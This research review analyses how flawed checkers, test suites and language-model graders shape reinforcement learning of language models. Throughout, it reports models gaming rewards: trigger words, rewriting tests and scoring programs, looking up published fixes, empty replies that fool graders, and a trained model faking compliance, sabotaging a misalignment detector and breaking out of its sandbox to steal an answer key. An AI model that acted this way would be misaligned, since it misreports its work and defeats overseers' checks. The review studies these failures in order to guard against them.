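Many training set-ups also penalise drift from the original model, which changes the theory's prediction. Rad and colleagues show that the share of wrong outputs then settles between zero and its original level, at a point that depends on J, so extra training cannot make up for the noise. Gupta and Joshi use this result to explain why another study, which trained for a fixed time with such a penalty, measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points under random flips. That study also left out the usual limit on the size of updates, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

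*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models checker errors as random, with separate rates for false positives and false negatives. Training on a faulty checker's rewards can also hurt performance outside the training task. Gupta and Joshi report that training on noisy rewards without a correction cut one small Llama model's score on a general science benchmark from 73.9% to 43.9%.

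All of these results except some of Cai and colleagues' assume that the checker's errors don't depend on the output's content. J averages over all wrong outputs, whereas training responds to the reward of each one. Suppose the checker in the running example rejects 5% of correct outputs at random, and the 10% of wrong outputs that it accepts all contain a phrase that guarantees a pass. J is high, at 0.85, but an output with the phrase always earns 1, while a correct output without it earns 0.95 on average, so training favours the phrase. If the generator comes to use the phrase in every wrong output but in none of its correct ones, the false positive rate reaches 100% and J falls to −0.05.

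### Planted errors in an arithmetic checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors by planting them in an otherwise exact checker. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a computer can always work out the true answer, the researchers could track both the model's real accuracy and the checker's error rates at every step. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 questions with four answers to each.

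They distinguish three ways a flawed checker can harm training. In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but ends up close to what it would have been with an exact checker. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stops short of that level. In a collapse, accuracy eventually falls, often to almost zero. The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions for some of the planted errors.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
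|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

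Some of the random errors did more than delay training. When the checker rejected half of OLMo's correct answers at random, the model finished at 80%, more than 13 points below the clean run.

Systematic false negatives did less harm than one might expect, even in an extreme case. Egashira and colleagues made one checker reject every answer in English, so almost no correct answers passed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then got better at arithmetic. OLMo kept writing in English but inserted repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector. A generator can get around this kind of false negative by changing how it writes, and after that only correct answers earn a reward. Changing how it writes doesn't help if the checker rejects everything on a given subject.

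The plateaus have a different cause. When the checker accepted answers close to the true value, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every group then consisted entirely of passes, which made every advantage in those groups zero, so the model learned little from the remaining 450 steps. Its answers were close enough to pass, and nothing in the training signal pushed them to become exact. By then a pass was almost no evidence of correctness, because wrong answers passed about as often as correct ones.

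The results held up in three repeated runs, with two other training algorithms and, in broad outline, with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

### Why one trigger word did more damage than another

The words "Certainly" and "python" each guarantee a pass, but the models learned different behavior with each. With "Certainly", the model opened its answer with the word and then mostly solved the problem correctly. Rewarding "python" also rewarded a way of working that gives wrong answers, because the model wrote out code as if it were going to run it and then made up the output. In the paper's example, the made-up result is −33.054 and the true answer is 79.637.

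Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They take all the outputs that contain a trigger $t$, work out the advantage each would have had under an exact checker, and average them:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs containing the trigger and $A^*$ is the advantage under the exact checker. If four of ten answers to a question are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. If five of the ten contain the trigger, the conditional advantage is +0.41 when three of those five are correct and −0.41 when only one is.

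To see how conditional advantage affects training, they collected three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its answers. They trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a checker that accepted anything containing the phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Real accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
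| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Accuracy plateaued when a phrase accompanied correct work, even if the phrase was fairly rare initially, because the model learned it along with the arithmetic. When a common phrase accompanied wrong work, accuracy collapsed. With "reason step by", for example, the model ended up repeating its instructions without giving an answer. Rarer phrases that accompanied wrong work tended to disappear and do no harm. Correct answers also earn a reward, so a habit that accompanies wrong answers can die out before training has reinforced it enough to persist.

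How often the model uses a trigger can therefore matter more than how bad the behaviour is. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" have almost the same conditional advantage, but one ruined the model and the other had almost no effect. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the error that had ruined the other models had no effect on it.

Some triggers, such as answer length, are common but hard to control. When the checker accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and training was only delayed. The exception was a range around 300, close to the length that answers reach anyway under an exact checker. A trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" triggered an automatic pass only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and training went almost normally.

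A checker's initial error rate doesn't show which of its errors training will exploit. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepts nearby answers so that it accepted them only on one side of the true value. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted and so lowered its initial false positive rate. But the models trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because it taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

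These experiments provide little evidence about very rare triggers, such as the one-in-a-million trick considered earlier, because every phrase in the comparison appeared in at least 5% of answers.

### Occasional access to an oracle

Egashira and colleagues also tried swapping in the exact checker at regular intervals. Using it on one step in ten turned the plateaus into something close to delays but slowed collapse only slightly. Stopping collapse took an exact check on every second step.

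In most of these runs, the models learned both to produce the trigger and to do the arithmetic correctly, so the flawed checker's false positive rate still rose to 100%. This explains why so little access to the exact checker was enough. Once the flawed checker passes everything, the steps it scores contribute nothing to the update, and the model learns only from the steps the exact checker scores.

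The flawed checker would be useless for deciding which of that model's outputs to accept, even though anyone who looked only at the model's accuracy would think the problem had gone away.

### False positives that nobody planted

Real test suites may not contain anything as easy to exploit as a magic word. Zhang studied the false positives that already exist in MBPP by training models on two sets of tests. One set of runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per task. The other used the extra tests from MBPP+, an extended version with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Each set had five runs of 400 steps, with the same model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct) and the same 250 training tasks. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main questions and the criteria for answering them before collecting the data.

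During training, the original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the larger tests. But on 292 tasks kept out of training, all scored with the larger tests, the models trained on the larger tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained on the original tests (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). The extra reward reflected lenient marking, with no measurable difference in the models' ability.

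Zhang had decided in advance to treat a gap below 1.5 points as harmless, and the upper bound was 0.75. This is less reassuring than it seems because both sides improved by only about 2 points on the held-out tasks overall. A gap of 0.75 would be more than a third of that improvement.

The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger tests also barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. It did not grow over 800 steps in a follow-up with two other small models, although the follow-up could easily have missed a rise of about four percentage points for one of them.

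Pure selection would explain the flat share, and other evidence also supports it. Zhang sampled the untrained models on the tasks where 11 recurring errors had appeared. For 9 of the 11, the typical wrong output was at least as common among passing programs before training as after it. A search for signs of deliberate cheating found none. Selection could still favour wrong work on some tasks, because in about 12% of groups with at least one pass, every pass was a false positive.

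As in the earlier calculations, though, a flat share doesn't mean that a pass keeps its value as evidence. If the pass rate rose from 50% to 60% and 15% of passes were wrong throughout, the likelihood ratio would drop from 7.7 to 5.4, assuming that the checker accepts all correct work. (These figures are an illustration, not Zhang's measurements.)

Zhang could also predict which tasks would produce false positives. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how often those that passed the original tests failed the larger ones. This rate had a correlation of 0.80 with the task's share of false positives in training. On tasks that this audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

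A program that fails the larger tests is not necessarily wrong, because those tests have faults too. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded false positives and judged that 47.6% were truly wrong code, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. The others failed for reasons such as the larger tests rejecting correct code, using inputs that the task did not allow, or expecting a different convention. The estimate started at 69% and fell as Zhang revised the rules for excusing a program. The two other models gave 45% and 63%.

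Gupta and Joshi class these false positives among the errors that a generator cannot exploit. That is true in that their share did not grow, but the models produced them freely and got the reward each time. These errors seem to differ from "python" in that they don't carry over from one task to the next. If a model can use a test suite's weakness on many tasks, Zhang's result is not evidence that training will leave it alone.

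The experiment also covers only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and tasks that need a few lines of code. Larger models may find weaknesses that these could not, and longer tasks leave more behaviour untested.

### Wrong patches that pass

Weak tests caused problems in software engineering before anyone used tests to train language models. Early systems for automated program repair searched through possible edits to a faulty program and kept any patch that passed the tests. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi and colleagues examined the patches reported for three such systems. The overwhelming majority were wrong, and most amounted to deleting functionality. The researchers then built a system that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the other three.

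Smith and colleagues reached a related conclusion the same year in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They tested patches on a second test suite that the repair tools had not used, and found that patches often passed the first suite without fixing the program in general. The tools did not train a model on the test results, but searching for any patch that passed was enough to produce overfitting. Deleting code also passes the tests for many programs, as long as the tests check that the faulty behaviour has gone and not that everything else still works.

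A recent audit by Rajan suggests that the tests used for today's coding agents have similar gaps. It covered SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, and R2E-Gym, a collection of coding environments. Gupta and Joshi report that an attacker making repeated attempts found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks and at least 25% of the R2E-Gym tasks. A single attempt was enough on 18.4% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. According to Zhang, Rajan also compared 134 public model submissions and found inflated pass rates on the tasks where a wrong patch could pass.

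These percentages are the share of tasks for which the attacker could find at least one wrong patch that passes, however unlikely a model would be to write it, so they are not false positive rates. The audit shows that the checkers accept wrong patches on at least a quarter of the sampled tasks, but not whether a model could find such patches during training. Rajan proposed an experiment on that question as the next step, and Zhang's study attempted one, though with much simpler tasks.

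### Linters and other indirect checks

A linter's verdict is less closely related to correctness than a test suite's. Suppose 90% of correct programs and 80% of wrong ones pass the linter without a warning. Then J, the difference between these rates, is 0.1, and the likelihood ratio of a pass is about 1.1. If the errors were random, training on this verdict alone would still improve the generator, but very slowly.

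A linter's errors are systematic. A function that just returns zero, whatever the task, can avoid every pattern the linter checks for, and the same trick works on almost any task. The conditional advantage of such code is negative wherever the model can sometimes solve the problem properly. By analogy with the arithmetic experiments, a model that already wrote trivial code fairly often could be expected to end up writing little else. Egashira and colleagues name static analysers as an attractive low-cost checker with this kind of systematic error, although their experiments use only the arithmetic task.

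Training has also led models to exploit another kind of indirect check. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which the model must find a general rule that sorts examples into classes. The checker tests only whether the examples get the right labels. Models trained with verifiable rewards often listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The checker was deterministic and made no mistakes about the labels, but it didn't test for the general rule that the task required.

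A linter's effect on training depends heavily on how the reward combines it with the tests. If a program must pass both, the linter cannot introduce false positives, because every accepted program still has to pass the tests. It will reject some correct programs, for instance over an unused variable, but a generator can usually learn to avoid that. If the reward instead adds points for clean code to points for passing tests, a program that fails every test can still earn something. On a hard task where no program in the group passes the tests, the rewards differ only in the linter's points, so the whole update pushes the generator towards code that looks tidy.

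## Test tampering and answer lookup by coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files and sometimes searches the web while it works on a task, so it can pass tests in ways that a model that only submits text cannot. The tests are often stored next to the code, and an agent with permission to edit them can change what counts as a pass. An agent with network access may find a fix that has already been published. A test suite normally detects neither because, as *The Verification Horizon* points out, the reward usually depends on the final state of the code, not on how the agent reached it.

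A gap in the tests lets through only the wrong programs that happen to fit it, whereas a test rewritten to succeed every time accepts anything. Suppose an agent rewrites the tests in a share $h$ of its attempts, whether or not its code is correct. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then

$$\frac{h + (1-h)s}{h + (1-h)f}$$

where $s$ and $f$ are still the shares of correct and wrong outputs that pass the original tests. The checker in the running example starts with a ratio of 9.5. If the agent tampers in 10% of its attempts, the ratio falls to 5.0, and at 50% it is 1.8. An agent that always tampers always passes, so its passes carry no information about its code.

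Altering the scoring program, which runs the tests and reports the result, has the same effect. Special-casing, where the agent writes code that returns the expected result for each input it can see, has a more limited effect. A pass still shows that the code works on those inputs, but not whether it works on others.

Answer lookup differs from all of these because the retrieved code is usually right. A pass is then good evidence that the patch works, but no evidence that the agent can fix a bug nobody has fixed before. This is a serious problem for benchmarks and training runs, which use old bugs to measure or teach the ability to fix new ones.

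### What agents did in the Qwen Team's training tasks

The Qwen Team measured how common these behaviours were in Qwen-Turbo, one of its internal models. The team had removed later changes from each project's history, because they might reveal the fix, and had cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. An automated reviewer examined the full record of each run, including commands, edits and network requests.

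| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| (All runs) | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Shaping the patch to suit the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the scoring program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Altering the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the published solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

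Only the two kinds of lookup were associated with above-average pass rates. The Qwen Team concludes that its precautions had removed much of the benefit of the other behaviours. That may be right, but agents may also tamper mostly when they are stuck, so the low pass rates could partly reflect hard tasks. Training reinforces a run based on how it compares with other attempts at the same task, so averages over all tasks can't show which behaviours are reinforced.

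Fitting the code to visible tests had a below-average pass rate, but based on the table, about 26% of all passing runs involved it, compared with about 5% for retrieving the published solution. Even for retrieval, the correlation with passing was only 0.054.

### Training with and without a monitor

The Qwen Team then trained Qwen-Turbo by reinforcement learning with and without a monitor of the agent's actions. The monitor checked each run's record against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request or searching for the identifier of the change that fixed the bug. A match lowered the reward. After each stretch of training, an automated reviewer looked through recent runs for new shortcuts, and the team added the recurring ones to the list.

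In the results on three versions of SWE-bench, a pass is "hacked" if the run triggered the monitor and "clean" otherwise. The column for all passes is the sum of the two.

| Benchmark | Training | All passes | Clean passes | Hacked passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No monitor | 77.84% | 36.49% | 41.35% |
| | Monitor | 65.68% | 64.98% | 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | No monitor | 74.49% | 50.73% | 23.76% |
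| | Monitor | 67.17% | 66.33% | 0.84% |
| SWE-bench Pro | No monitor | 54.04% | 33.43% | 20.61% |
| | Monitor | 50.40% | 50.27% | 0.13% |
| Average | No monitor | 68.79% | 40.22% | 28.57% |
| | Monitor | 61.09% | 60.53% | 0.56% |

With the monitor, hacked passes fell from 28.57% to 0.56% on average, and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The model without the monitor passed more often on all three benchmarks, so it would have looked better on test results alone, but more than half of its passes on SWE-bench Verified were hacked.

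In the unmonitored run, the pass rate held up during training, but clean passes dropped sharply towards the end. Selection alone would have made both clean and hacked passes more common, so the drop suggests that the agent had learned to use shortcuts in place of work it could previously do.

However, the evaluation counted a pass as clean if the monitor did not flag it, and the monitored model had been trained to avoid triggering that same monitor. If the model had found a shortcut missing from the monitor's list, passes that used it would have counted as clean. Updating the list reduces this risk, but the reviewer that proposes new patterns is also automated and may miss some shortcuts.

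The definition may also make the unmonitored model look worse than it is. A run counts as hacked if the agent opened a suspicious page, even if the agent could have solved the problem without that page. The model's ability without shortcuts could therefore be well above 40%, and the 20-point gain combines the effect of fewer shortcuts with any improvement in skill. Separating the two would require testing both models where no shortcut is available.

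### Cheating inherited from training examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied how tampering starts, using a puzzle whose answers a computer can check exactly. The model has to combine a few numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It receives one file with the puzzle and a space for the answer, and another that tests the answer, and it can edit both. The researchers kept the original puzzle, so they could tell which passes were false.

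Eight models were first trained with GRPO and rewarded when the test passed. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to tamper with the test file. The other six got better at the puzzle instead, although they had the same access to the file.

The researchers then prepared these six models by distillation, a common method in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's outputs. They collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. o4-mini had tampered in about 190 of these (about 1.2%), which it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. This filter relied on the same test, so it discarded o4-mini's honest failures but kept its successful tampering.

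All six models still tampered very little when reinforcement learning began. Within about 100 steps, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had started to exploit the test, and they eventually tampered in 80–90% of attempts at the peak. In a final evaluation without random sampling, 96.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's outputs passed the test with a wrong answer. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the tampering examples before distillation, the same reinforcement learning produced almost no tampering in Qwen2.5-7B.

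Such a small share of examples can matter because it can make the model try the exploit often enough to show up in sampled attempts. A model that tampered at the same rate as its examples would do so in 1.2% of attempts. About 18% of groups of 16 attempts would then contain at least one tampered pass, far more than for the one-in-a-million trick considered earlier.

Distillation had less effect on some models. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever tampered afterward, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. But the effect can depend on the share of training examples that show tampering. In another test, the researchers fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied that share. At 5%, or 100 examples, Llama-3.2-3B eventually tampered in about 80% of attempts. The original data contained more tampering examples but at a lower concentration, so concentration seems to matter more than number for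 these small models. The researchers did not report this test for Llama-3.1-8B.

Models may also learn a particular method of tampering from the examples. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen examples of o4-mini tampering, almost always disabled the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had not, left the test alone and changed the target to a number it could reach. The comparison involves only one model of each kind, so the difference could have another cause.

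The effects extended beyond the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. A language model judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests had cheated, for instance by copying the expected results into the code. After both stages of training, the share of cheating solutions had risen from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. The judge's agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial, so the exact figures are uncertain. Neither model had practised this kind of cheating on the puzzle, which suggests that a general tendency to cheat carried over rather than one specific trick.

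### Failed attempts, retreat and return

Wu and Tang (2026) found in *From Rebound to Remedy* that tampering can also develop without examples. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A program that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing every test earned another 3. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, but nothing in the prompt suggested doing so.

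Training went through three phases in all five repetitions with each model. For roughly the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their own programs failed the new tests. They then tried to solve the problems and mostly failed. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time writing tests that could not fail, and this soon became their main strategy. A low rate of tampering in the middle of a run is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped tampering.

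By the end of training, Phi tampered on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%. When Wu and Tang removed access to the test function, Phi solved only 1.2% of the problems and Llama 1.9%. Copies trained without access solved 15.2% and 6.8%, respectively, so learning to tamper had left the models with less real skill.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to tampering because honest solutions earned too little reward, and tested this in two ways. Given easier problems, Phi kept solving them honestly and never returned to tampering, while Llama, which solved fewer, still did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions, out of 256 attempts per step, could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models returned to tampering sooner. The second test is stronger evidence because the problems stayed the same and only the reward available for honest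 solutions changed.

The extra weight that GRPO gives to rare passes helps to explain the effect. A tampered attempt that is the only pass in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, but if eight other attempts pass honestly, it gets only +0.88. (The calculation treats every failing attempt as earning the same reward.)

Wu and Tang do not claim that open access to the test function is typical of real systems, and they note that restricting an agent's permissions is generally simpler than their proposed training method.

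### Anthropic's production environments

Companies' own training tasks can have similar weaknesses. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model in real programming environments after giving it hints about how to manipulate the reward. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model learned to cheat and also began to reason about harmful goals and fake compliance with safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. If such a model wrote a checker, a pass could be unreliable even for work the model had no part in.

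Because of the hints, the study can't show how easily a model would discover the exploits unaided. The wider misbehaviour has also been harder to reproduce than the cheating. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment*, these open models cheated consistently but misbehaved in other ways only inconsistently.

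MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced its other misbehaviour. The model still cheats, however, so a pass is no better as evidence that its code is correct.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a follow-up published in August, describes training a large model on 80 of the company's real environments. Either a model had exploited each one during an actual training run, or reviewers had found that it could be exploited. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, report that in simulated cybersecurity tests this model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack. In tests with no obvious grader and no reward to gain from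 misbehaving, the trained model seemed well behaved.

The researchers chose environments with known weaknesses, so the result doesn't show what a normal mix of tasks would produce. But such weaknesses do occur in practice. In an April 2026 review, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production environments for problems, including broken tasks and faulty settings as well as exploitable rewards. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

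Two months before that review, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun adding notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

### Access, prior knowledge and honest reward

Researchers who try to make models tamper don't always succeed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of deliberately exploitable checker, plus a secure one for comparison. The problem descriptions contained clues to the weaknesses. The researchers tried many forms of reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between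 the exploitable checker's reward and the secure one's grew five times more slowly than the reward itself. Part of that gap came from genuine attempts at a solution that had bugs the weaker tests missed.

EleutherAI trained Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 371 examples covering 13 of 26 kinds of exploit, then tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, both models succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Models with similar ability to find exploits can therefore differ widely in how readily they use them.

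But the difference does not make Qwen models safe in general, as the results for Qwen3-8B show:

| Experiment | Opportunity | Examples of cheating beforehand | Result for Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 26 kinds of exploit, with clues | None | Little or no learned cheating |
| Khalifa and colleagues, without distillation | Open test file on every task | None | No learned tampering |
| Khalifa and colleagues, after distillation | Open test file on every task | 1.2% of examples | Tampering peaked at 80–90% |
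| Wu and Tang | Open test function on every task | None | 75.2% tampering after training |

The two rows for Khalifa and colleagues isolate the effect of the preparation, and their filtering test with Qwen2.5-7B links that effect to the tampering examples. The contrast with Wu and Tang's result is harder to interpret, because the tasks and training settings differed too. A plausible explanation is that Wu and Tang's model could rarely earn reward honestly, since Qwen3-8B solved only 24.5% of the LeetCode problems even with their most effective countermeasure. The variety of exploits in EleutherAI's setup may also have made them slower to learn, since a trick that worked on one problem would often fail on the next.

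Access to the tests is the only condition necessary for tampering. Wu and Tang trained their two main models without access to the test function. When the researchers later gave them access, the models tampered on only 2.5% and 1.9% of problems. Developers can make test files read-only, but blocking every way to find a published answer is harder, especially when an agent needs the internet for legitimate work.

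A model may not learn to cheat even when all three conditions are met. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that honest solutions would fail. The prompt also contained hints about how to pass anyway. In some runs the model never learned to cheat during the 24 training steps, while in the others its cheating rate reached nearly 100%.

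When Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable, nearly every run learned to cheat within 10 to 15 steps. The documents both described the exploits and presented them favourably, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

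## Language models used as graders

When a grader runs outside an agent's workspace, the agent has no test file to rewrite. But the agent still writes the output that the grader reads, so it can pass by exploiting the grader's biases instead of doing the task.

Developers accept this risk because, for many tasks, no mechanical test can check what they want. A program can count the words in medical advice but can't check whether the advice is safe. Graders also help where a mechanical check exists but is too strict. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that rule-based answer matchers rejected 14% of correct mathematics answers on average, including an answer of 45° when the key had π/4. On a set of science questions, the three matchers they tested rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers.

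### Forms of grading

A grader can compare an output with a reference answer, score it against a rubric, or judge it with only the task to go on, which is called open judgement. Another kind of grader, the process reward model, scores each step of a solution, so it can give less than full marks to a right answer reached through a bad step.

A rubric grader works through a list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a common formula for turning its verdicts into a reward:

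$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the grader judges that the output meets it and 0 otherwise. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might have three criteria: telling the reader to call an ambulance (weight 5), asking how long the pain has lasted (weight 3) and explaining likely causes (weight 2). An answer that meets the first and third scores 0.7.

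### Wrong verdicts and wrong criteria

That score can be misleading in two ways. The grader can make a verdict error, such as wrongly crediting the answer with asking about duration, which raises the score to 1.0. The criteria can also be at fault. If none of the three covers drugs, an answer that meets them all and then recommends a dangerous drug earns 1.0 even from a grader that makes no mistakes.

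Let $R^*$ be the score with a correct verdict on every criterion, and $u$ the score the answer deserves by the standard of intent. The total error is then

$$R - u = (R - R^*) + (R^* - u)$$

The first bracket is verdict error and the second is criterion error. A better grader reduces only verdict error. Training raises $R$, whether by improving the answer, fooling the grader or exploiting a gap in the rubric.

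When a grader has a reference answer, its only criterion is whether the output matches that answer, so there is less room for criterion error. But the reference answer can be wrong, and then even a grader that compares outputs with it perfectly will reward wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks.

### Graders with a reference answer

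When one of their training runs collapsed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered how badly a grader's verdicts can fail (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with four responses to each. Qwen2.5-72B graded each response yes or no, given the question and the reference answer.

During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the model drifted far from its starting point despite a small penalty on drift. The researchers then gave it 5,000 new questions. In 94% of cases it wrote only a two-word heading announcing some reasoning, and the remaining responses were similar opening lines. None contained an answer, but the grader accepted about 90% of them, so that was its false positive rate on this model. Many ordinary solutions begin with such a line, so the exploit was probably easy to find, because the model only had to stop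 early.

Zhao and colleagues then tested other graders with ten replies that contained no answer, including single punctuation marks and generic opening lines in several languages. They paired each reply with questions from five collections. The table compares the results with each grader's accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary answers.

| Grader | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty replies accepted (average) | Empty replies accepted (worst case) |
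|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (Qwen2.5-7B trained to grade) | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicts the results in the other columns. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate, but one accepted more than four times as many empty replies as the other. An accuracy test built from real attempts at a problem contains few empty replies, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a generator starts to write them.

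Removing the question from the prompt greatly reduced false acceptances in mathematics. On school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 87.6% of empty replies when it saw the question and none when it saw only the response and the reference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large graders tend to solve the problem themselves, find that their solution matches the reference, and accept the response without properly checking it. Removing the question works less well for open-ended answers, because a grader often needs the question to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. On one collection of general reasoning questions, removing it lowered the acceptance rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

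### A more accurate grader that failed in training

Huang and colleagues tested whether improving a grader's accuracy makes it a better reward. They first ran a rule-based answer matcher, then used a grader only on the answers the matcher rejected. More than 99% of the answers the matcher accepts are correct, so this design keeps most of the matcher's reliability, and the grader can still accept correct answers in unusual formats.

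The researchers fine-tuned a copy of one grader, a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 20,000 examples of grading. On a fixed set of answers that the matcher had not accepted, the fine-tuned copy recognised 62% of the correct answers, up from 49% for the original. Of the answers it accepted, 73% were correct, up from 68%.

In training, the fine-tuned copy did worse. The generator was Qwen2.5-7B. At each checkpoint, the researchers used GPT-4o as an oracle to check the generator's responses to 1,000 training questions. The reward stayed close to the oracle's score for about 450 steps, then surged, while the oracle's score eventually fell steeply. The generator had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening bracket, or with long stretches of gibberish.

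The same thing happened on a second mathematics collection after about 400 steps and on science questions after about 200. The table gives the score of each run's best checkpoint, averaged across benchmarks except in the science column, which has only one. General-Verifier is a grader from another research group.

| Reward | First mathematics collection | Second mathematics collection | Science |
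|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Matcher alone | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Matcher and General-Verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| Matcher and fine-tuned grader | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

The score reached 57.3% with the original small grader, which the researchers used only on the first collection, and the reward stayed close to the oracle's. A grader can therefore add something a matcher misses. But with the fine-tuned copy, most of that gain disappeared on the first collection, and the model ended up slightly worse on science questions than before training.

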